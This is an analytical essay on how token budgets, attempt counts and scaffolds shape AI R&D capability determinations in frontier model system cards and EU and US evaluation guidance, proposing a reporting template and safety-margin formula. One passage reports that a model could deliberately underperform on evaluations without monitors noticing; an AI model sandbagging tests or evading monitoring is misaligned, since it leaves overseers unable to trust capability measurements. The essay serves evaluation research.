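| Scaffold | Various tools, prompts refined after failures, self-reflection and external memory | How the experimental scaffold worked and what it cost |
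| Faults | Grading failures, constraint violations, and problems with submission formats and validation | How many trials they affected |

Without a stated token limit, the reader can't tell how much work "30 trials" represents. At $0.50 per million tokens, 30 trials of 1 million tokens cost $15, while 30 trials of 100 million cost $1,500. The omission matters mainly for tasks the model failed, such as the complex compiler tests, because the model may have run out of tokens.

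The same card gives more detail about cyber tests. It states that Anthropic's cyber scores are pass@30, and for the public benchmark Cybench it reports both an average of 93% with a single attempt and a score of 100% with 30 trials. It also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, tested Opus 4.6 for a week, using tens of millions of tokens and letting sessions run for several days.

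A reported token limit is useful only if it is correct. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28 and six days later changed "a 1M token limit" in one section to "an unlimited token budget". The correction makes any low score in that section much stronger evidence of what the model can't do.

### The staff survey

With most of the automated tests saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 had a more than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools.

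Earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users of Claude, who may do work that is unusually easy to automate. This one therefore included people in infrastructure and maintenance roles, but Anthropic acknowledges that people without much experience of a model find it hard to judge what it can do.

At first, 11 of the 16 thought a replacement was unlikely, 3 thought it was likely with the improvements, and 2 thought the model could already do the job. Several of the last five had given other answers that conflicted with this view, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The card's summary gives the final result as 0 out of 16.

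Anthropic reasonably asked about contradictory answers, but because it followed up only with these five respondents, the number of worrying answers could fall but not rise. Someone who answered "unlikely" because they had imagined too hard a threshold would still have been counted that way. Anthropic also hadn't set a rule-out threshold for the survey in advance. It expected a model at AI R&D-4 to get "many affirmative responses", so it had to decide after seeing the answers whether 5 out of 16 was "many".

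The rest of the survey was mixed. Respondents estimated that Opus 4.6 made them between 30% and 700% more productive, with a median of 100%. Some reported that it had completed week-long tasks in less than a day with some guidance. Others found that it had trouble keeping track of large codebases and revising its plans in light of new information. Separately, Anthropic looked at internal use and found a significant number of real research tasks that the model failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. This is probably the card's best evidence that the model has not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, because it doesn't depend on anyone's forecast, but Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks there were or how much help the model had.

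Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but called the case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said that models would very likely cross the threshold in the near future. It also decided to publish a Sabotage Risk Report for Opus 4.6, in line with the written case its policy requires at AI R&D-4. This seems sensible, because a developer that can't tell which side of a threshold a model is on can still take at least some of the precautions that apply above it.

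### METR's review

Anthropic used the survey again in its February 2026 Risk Report. The report concluded that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only that evidence to rely on.

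METR agreed with Anthropic's verdict on Opus 4.6 because of evidence from after the release, including METR's own evaluations and months of public use without any credible reports that the model was automating a dangerous field of science. A developer can't wait for months of public use before deciding whether to release a model, so METR's agreement supports Anthropic's verdict more than the method Anthropic used to reach it.

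METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026, updated version) criticizes the survey because the lowest probability staff could choose was "<50%". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answers as sixteen who put it at 1%, but only the second group's views would support the claim that the risk is very low. METR suggests adding an option for less than 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

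METR also thinks the wording may have encouraged reassuring answers. The ASL-4 safety level was mentioned in the survey's title, and staff read in the opening that their answers would be a main input for ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

More seriously, the survey asked staff to judge the upper bound of elicitation, which METR doubts they can do. Its randomised trials on AI and developer productivity have made METR sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work. It is especially sceptical when people have to judge how much a model could improve with more elicitation and haven't spent much time with it. The kernel result shows how difficult that is, since one experimental scaffold more than doubled the best speed-up. A survey can't replace a well-elicited test if respondents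 have to guess what the test would find.

The count of 0 out of 16 was itself wrong, because one of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question and Anthropic counted this as a negative answer. After the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one didn't say. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, so it left the objection out of its updated review. The sample is also small. If the 15 were a random sample of the technical staff, up to 18% could still hold the opposite view, at 95% confidence.

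METR's last major objection, which would apply even to a perfect survey, was that AI could greatly speed up research without completely replacing researchers. For example, it might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research, but was therefore uncertain whether that was enough to consider the risk low.

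The review wasn't fully independent, because METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic veto the review's publication. Anthropic allowed it and redacted nothing.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, came under a new version of the policy, and its system card has a section on the change. According to hugobowne's summary of the card (*Section 2*), the new version puts less emphasis on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic now also publishes regular Risk Reports covering all its models.

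Developers can still use automated tests to compare models. In June, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross the AI R&D threshold because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. A suite that can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold can still support this kind of argument, provided that both models get comparable budgets and scaffolds. But the argument also depends on the verdict on the stronger model being correct. Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers and on the expected trend, and if that was a mistake, Sonnet 5 could be over the threshold too.

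Comparison with an older model gives less reassurance when the new model is as good or better. Anthropic described Claude Opus 5's AI research capabilities as comparable to those of Mythos 5. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 put Mythos 5.1 well below the company's researchers and engineers, and three weeks later its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed the new model "at or slightly above" Mythos 5.1. Small gains can add up to a large one, and Anthropic warned in the Opus 4.6 card that gradual improvements on a biology test could hide the crossing of an important threshold.

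Besides these comparisons, METR's external tests of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 were consistent with Anthropic's conclusions. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic also looked at the pace of its own research and found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. This addresses METR's point that AI could speed up research without fully automating it.

The median respondent already reported that Opus 4.6 doubled their individual productivity, but doubling overall progress is much harder. For example, if half of a project's time goes into writing code and half into waiting for experiments, an AI that doubles coding speed makes the whole project only a third faster.

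The next card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's findings from the card. METR found that the model solves most of the tasks in an internal benchmark based on unpublished academic research, whose tasks represent roughly a month of work. The model also nearly saturates a long internal task, of which earlier models solved between half and three quarters. A working month is about four times as long as the 40-hour marks in suite 1, so Anthropic had found much longer tests by then, and the model had already nearly saturated one of them.

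METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research at Anthropic. METR had tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released, which makes it safer to rule out this capability in the released version.

The evidence on acceleration was much closer to the threshold. Anthropic stated that its use of the model did not double its overall progress in AI research. But thezvi reports a point estimate of 1.88 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 repeated fits, the estimate was 2 or more. Since the interval includes the threshold of 2, the verdict should have been "undetermined". thezvi goes further and argues that Anthropic should have treated the threshold as reached. A few days earlier, METR had estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 times, possibly up to 3, but for a different internal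 model.

One day after the release, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold after all. It did so in an update to its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Under the policy, the threshold applies when Anthropic either observes or expects enough acceleration, and the company based its decision on what it expects from future models. Including expectations is useful when suites saturate quickly, because a developer can act on a trend before any single measurement clearly exceeds the threshold, but it also makes the decision harder for outsiders to check.

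### OpenAI's determinations

OpenAI assesses AI research as "AI self-improvement", one of the capabilities in its Preparedness Framework. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has separate sections for the evaluations OpenAI uses to decide whether a model reaches the High level and for purely informational assessments, so readers can see which results the decision depends on. In the Opus 4.6 card, by contrast, Anthropic listed its two suites as AI R&D-4 evaluations and then explained that they no longer counted towards the rule-out.

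OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol does not, according to the card as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Astra is the first model above this threshold that OpenAI has released outside the company.

The budget matters much more for the verdict on Sol, which might have reached the threshold with more tokens or attempts. Sol may also be cheaper than Astra. On OWE-Bench, the earlier GPT-6.1 Sol scored only 3 points lower than GPT-6 Astra and cost less than a quarter as much per attempt. If the newer models have a similar price difference, someone could run Sol four times for the price of one Astra run. A test that gives each model the same number of attempts could then put them on different sides of a threshold even though they can do about the same work for the same money.

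OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests in which an automated attacker tries over several turns to get the model to give harmful help. For each number of attempts the attacker gets, the card reports how often the model gives no unsafe help in any of them. It also reports 95% intervals for a separate test with fixed attack prompts. If a developer plotted its autonomy scores against the number of attempts in the same way, readers could see how many attempts it takes to cross a rule-out threshold.

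Published scores can also change after a release. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench results 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. HealthBench doesn't test AI research ability, but a similar correction to an autonomy score near its threshold could change the conclusion drawn from it.

The GPT-6 Astra card also reports that, in adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without OpenAI's monitors noticing. If a model did this in an autonomy suite, its capability curve would be low and flat, like that of a model that lacks the ability, and a larger budget wouldn't solve the problem. The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that Astra underperforms on its own initiative. But they mean a developer can't rely on monitoring alone to establish that a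 low score is genuine.

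## Reporting budget assumptions in a risk determination

Readers can check a risk determination if it comes with a one-page record of the protocol, alongside the threshold, the score and its interval. The Opus 4.6 system card had no such record and left out the token limit.

### A reporting template

The table shows such a record filled in for the invented suite of 40 research-engineering tasks. The entries on time, GPUs, tuning and cheating are also invented.

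| What to report | Why readers need it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget and what it counts | A limit on output tokens alone allows much more work than the same limit on all tokens | 10 million per run, including input, output and reasoning |
| Time and turn limits | Either can stop a run before the tokens run out | 8 hours, no turn limit |
| Attempts and selection rule | The same runs can produce a low average and a high best-of-five | Five runs per task. Average 47%, or 60% if the grader picks the best run |
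| Feedback | An agent that learns its answer is wrong can try another | None on submissions, but the agent can run its own tests |
| Scaffold and tuning | A poor scaffold can hide an ability | A: plain loop with compaction, no tuning, 47%. B: three days of tuning on other tasks, 52% |
| Compute for experiments | Experiments can cost more than the model | One GPU for up to 2 hours per run, about $5 |
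| Cost per run | Readers can compare it with what someone would pay | At most $10, half of it for tokens at $0.50 per million (November 2026 prices) |
| Curve and growth at the limit | If the curve is rising, the score is only a lower bound | A: 34% at 1 million tokens, 44% at 5 million, 47% at 10 million. Growth of 10 points per tenfold increase |
| Runs that hit a limit | Only these runs could have gained from a higher limit | A: 40 of 200 hit the token limit, none the time limit |
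| Cheating | The way evaluators count it can change the result several-fold | Counts as failure. Reviewers read all 198 successful runs and found none |
| Actor the budget stands for | A generous budget for a user can be tiny for a developer | The developer, at about 1 billion tokens ($500) per task plus experiments |

If space is short, the last four rows and the cost per run are the ones to keep. They show that the 40 runs that hit the limit could have raised the 47% to as much as 67%, and that the test used a hundredth of the tokens the developer would use. A reader can reject the rule-out from those two facts without seeing the scaffold's code.

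For the cheating row, NIST, the US standards agency that includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), suggests reviewing transcripts with AI tools, closing loopholes and putting clear rules in the prompts. It also suggests standardising what agents may do on each benchmark, which makes cheating easier to catch.

A developer could summarise this evaluation in one sentence that overclaims:

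> The model scored 47% on our research-engineering suite, below the 50% threshold, so it cannot do AI research on its own.

The score and the threshold are correct, but the sentence leaves out the higher score with scaffold B and treats a $10 test as a limit on what the model can do. A better version states the budget:

> With up to 10 million tokens per run, the model scored 47% with one scaffold and 52% with another, against a threshold of 50%. The 47% score was still rising at the token limit, and we would spend about 100 times as many tokens on such a task ourselves, so we cannot use this suite to rule out that the model can do our research alone.

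### What rules and guidance require

The closest thing to a legal requirement is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signing the code is voluntary, companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and enforcement by the Commission starts on August 2, 2026.

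Signatories promise "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Their elicitation methods should "minimise the risk of under-elicitation", for example by "adapting test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, and tools". Signatories also have to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" and "match the expected use context".

The duty to match misuse actors suits cyberattacks, where an evaluator can estimate what an attacker would spend. For AI research, the context of use matters more because the main user is the developer. If a company lets agents work on its own research for days, a test that stops after an hour doesn't match that use. The European Commission cites the same paragraph in an answer about how the rules apply to AI agents.

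Evaluation teams must also get "adequate compute budgets, including to allow for sufficiently long model evaluation runs", and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Developers have to tell the EU's AI Office "how the model was elicited". But these provisions don't specify the size of the budget in tokens or attempts, so two companies could test at $5 and $500 per task and both claim to comply. One developer had reported flexible token limits for its cyber tests by late 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

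US guidance is voluntary too. In January 2026, CAISI published NIST AI 800-2, a draft of "preliminary best practices" for automated benchmarks. A rule on budgets would belong in its section on analysing and reporting results, but NIST's announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, doesn't mention budgets. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes agent evaluations from its own best practices and refers evaluators to the NIST draft and an example protocol by METR.

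The AI industry's guidance is general. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, says in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that valid findings call for "proper elicitation of model capabilities, consistent testing protocols across models", suitable controls and rigorous analysis. In a passage about fine-tuning, the Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* advises against assuming "an adversary of unlimited resources". That is a good reason to name the actor, but it doesn't specify how much that actor would spend.

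METR describes its elicitation guidelines as priorities for "approximating the full potential capability of an AI agent". METR's *autonomy evals guide* calls them "a reasonable attempt to balance safety vs cost". Neither description specifies how many tokens that takes.

The most specific advice is in AISI's study from June 2026, in which McFadyen and colleagues make three recommendations:

1. Report "capability over a range of inference-time compute", including the high end, which shows what well-funded actors could do, and the low end, which shows what is within reach of others.
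2. Treat "protocol choices as part of the evaluation design", document them, and justify them by the purpose of the test or the actor it represents.
3. Compare models "at matched budgets within a large, shared compute range" when tracking trends.

These recommendations don't set a minimum budget either, but following the first one shows readers where the tested range ends and whether the score was still rising there.

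Companies' reports have also lacked some of this information in other fields. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports for Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. None of the three gave full details of elicitation or specified concretely what result would prove its conclusion wrong.

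### Setting a safety margin

A score just below the threshold isn't enough to rule out the capability, because a larger budget or a better scaffold could raise it to the threshold. The European Commission's Code requires a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation, the accuracy of similar assessments in the past and improvements in capability after the test. It gives no formula for calculating the margin.

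One simple method is to add up everything that could raise the score before the next review. The rule-out holds only if

*s* + *g* log₁₀(*B*_ref / *B*_test) + *e* + *u* < threshold.

Here *s* is the highest score with any scaffold at the largest token budget tested, *B*_test, and *g* is the growth in score per tenfold increase in tokens. *B*_ref is the number of tokens the actor could afford by the next review, *e* is the allowance for better scaffolds, and *u* is the statistical uncertainty.

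The rule-out in the example fails whatever margin is used, because the 52% score with scaffold B is already above the threshold. Suppose instead that a weaker model scores 20% on the same 40 tasks with 100 million tokens per run. Six of its 200 runs succeeded only after the first 10 million tokens, so the last tenfold increase added 3 points. With so few successes, the true gain could be about 6 points, and the evaluator should use the higher figure. The developer would spend $500 per task, which buys 1 billion tokens now and would buy 2 billion if prices halved before the next review.

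| Part of the sum | Points |
|---|---|
| Highest score at 100 million tokens | 20 |
| Growth up to 2 billion tokens (6 × log₁₀ 20) | 8 |
| Better scaffold | 6 |
| Uncertainty about new tasks of the same kind | 12 |
| Total | 46 |

The total is 4 points below the threshold, so the rule-out holds. If the score grew by 10 points per tenfold increase, the total would be 51 and the rule-out would fail, even though the measured score is 30 points below the threshold.

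Adding the parts together is cautious, because they are unlikely to all be at their worst at once. But a larger budget and a better scaffold both raise the score, so an evaluator can't expect their effects to cancel out as random errors might.

The allowance for scaffolds is the hardest to justify. The 6 points match what Li, Yang and colleagues gained from a tuned scaffold on new tasks of the same kind. Starace found a 28-point gap between two scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7, and an allowance that size would be far too large for this rule-out. An evaluator can get a better estimate by measuring how much last year's model improves with this year's scaffold. This also shows whether last year's margin was large enough. METR lists a short research report on studies that could help evaluators set such a margin for improvements made after training.

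The evaluator should fix the margin before seeing the scores. Otherwise they may be tempted to choose one that leaves the total at 49.

### When to reopen a determination

The EU Code requires developers to state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. They must update their report to the AI Office if something materially undermines that justification. The Code's examples include an "increase in inference compute", new tools, further training and better evaluation methods. If a developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed version on the market. Developers must also send updates on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

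The Code leaves it to developers to decide how large a change has to be. The sum above provides concrete limits for the weaker model:

| What changes | When to reopen |
|---|---|
| Tokens get cheaper | $500 buys more than about 10 billion tokens |
| Someone builds a better scaffold | It adds more than 10 points on tasks not used for tuning |
| Agents run for longer in real use | A run exceeds 100 million tokens, the longest tested |
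| The curve proves steeper than expected | New tests show growth of more than 9 points per tenfold increase |

Each limit assumes that the other figures stay the same. Two changes that are each smaller than their limits can together use up the margin, so it is safer to redo the whole calculation whenever any figure changes.

AISI warns that as tokens get cheaper, more people will be able to afford capabilities that were once too expensive. How soon this matters depends on how steeply a model's score rises with its token budget. The weaker model would still have a margin if prices halved and then fell a further fivefold. If its score rose by only 3 points per tenfold increase in tokens, it would still have a margin after a fall of about 500-fold.

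The developer can check the third condition in its own logs. The margin already allows for runs of up to 2 billion tokens, so a run of 200 million doesn't refute the verdict. But that part of the margin is an extrapolation, and a run of this length shows whether it was right. If the agent finished a project that the suite's results had made seem out of reach, the developer should test the model again. Runs this long may come soon after release, since the longest turns in Claude Code nearly doubled in three months.

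If the curve was still rising at the end of the test, the evaluator shouldn't wait for outside events before testing at a higher limit. The report can set a date for that test. The EU Code allows lighter tests in the meantime, at trigger points that a developer can define by the amount of inference compute, among other things.

### The cost of large budgets

Running all 200 attempts in the example with 1 billion tokens each would cost up to $100,000 per scaffold for tokens alone. This is more than many outside evaluators can afford, and a developer with dozens of suites might not want to pay it for each one. The Frontier Model Forum notes that evaluations vary greatly in the resources they need and the strength of their evidence, so an evaluator should save the largest budgets for verdicts that depend on them.

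The evaluator can usually spend much less than the full amount by continuing only the runs that hit the limit. Here, continuing those 40 runs costs at most $20,000. AISI's full evaluation of 107 tasks, with five runs of up to 50 million tokens each, would cost at most about $13,000 at $0.50 per million tokens. These sums are small for a company deciding whether its model can automate research.

Outside evaluators may not have the money for longer runs, even though the EU Code requires developers to give independent evaluators adequate resources, including compute. If nobody pays for those runs, the evaluator can publish the result for the budget it tested and report the verdict at larger budgets as undetermined.

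Predicting the results of large-budget runs from short runs would save more. With 20 short runs, Jorgensen and colleagues could tell model generations apart but could not predict which new tasks a model would become able to solve. They conclude that evaluators will have to keep raising token budgets and can use such predictions alongside the larger tests.

Evaluators can check a simple forecast against runs they already have. In the example, scaffold A's score rose from 34% to 44% between 1 and 5 million tokens. At the same gain per doubling of tokens, it would reach 48% at 10 million, and it actually reached 47%. Extending the curve to 1 billion tokens at the rate observed between 5 and 10 million gives 67%, but an accurate forecast over one doubling is weak evidence that a forecast over a further hundredfold increase will be accurate.

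The gain from each tenfold increase in tokens can also change, as in *When Agents Slow Down*, where it peaked and then shrank. Extrapolating from the steepest part of such a curve overestimates the score, while extrapolating from before growth speeds up underestimates it, which is the more dangerous mistake for a rule-out.

For now, a forecast above the threshold is a good reason to withhold a rule-out or pay for longer runs. A forecast below it isn't enough to justify a rule-out, because a longer run might unexpectedly let the model solve the task that matters.

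### Disclosure to attackers and competitors

Publishing a token limit or a number of attempts doesn't show attackers how to carry out an attack, but if the success rate is still rising with budget, they can infer from the curve that spending more is likely to work. In cybersecurity, this could be a reason to give the exact curve only to governments and trusted evaluators. The risk is smaller for AI research because the actor of concern is mainly the developer, which already has the results.

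Competitors could learn from the reported details how efficiently a model uses tokens, or copy a good scaffold. A developer can reduce this risk by rounding budgets to the nearest power of ten and by describing the scaffold and its tuning without publishing the prompts. Readers could still distinguish a $10 test from a $1,000 one.

Under the EU Code, the AI Office gets the full report, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The public gets a summary if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the developer may remove sensitive commercial information from it. The summary needs only "high-level descriptions" of the results, so a developer could probably comply without publishing any token limits. Outsiders would then have to trust the AI Office to check the budget.

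The AI Office also gets at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and these samples can be whole trajectories. Five are enough to help show how the agent works but too few to find rare problems reliably. If the agent cheated in 5% of its runs, five random trajectories would include a case only 23% of the time, and it would take 59 to have a 95% chance of including one. The AI Office can request more, and developers must also supply any trajectory that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

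### Comparison with older models

If evaluators raise the budget and improve the scaffold for every new model, a higher score may partly reflect the new protocol. They should therefore report one result under a fixed protocol, to track trends, and another with the best available elicitation, for the rule-out. This can take little extra compute, because evaluators can get the new model's score at the old token limit from the logs of the long runs and check it with a few separate runs.

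Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so matching the old limit is not enough to compare model generations. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing them over a wide shared range of token limits, which means evaluators have to retest older models while they are still available.

An unequal comparison can also lead a developer to skip safeguards. Under the EU Code, a developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one if it scores no higher on suitable light benchmarks and the developer has no other reason to expect more risk. The developer then doesn't need to get an independent external evaluation of the model or publish a summary of its report. But two models can tie at 1 million tokens and score very differently at 100 million. The developer should check that a tie still holds at the reference budget before relying on it to skip further tests.
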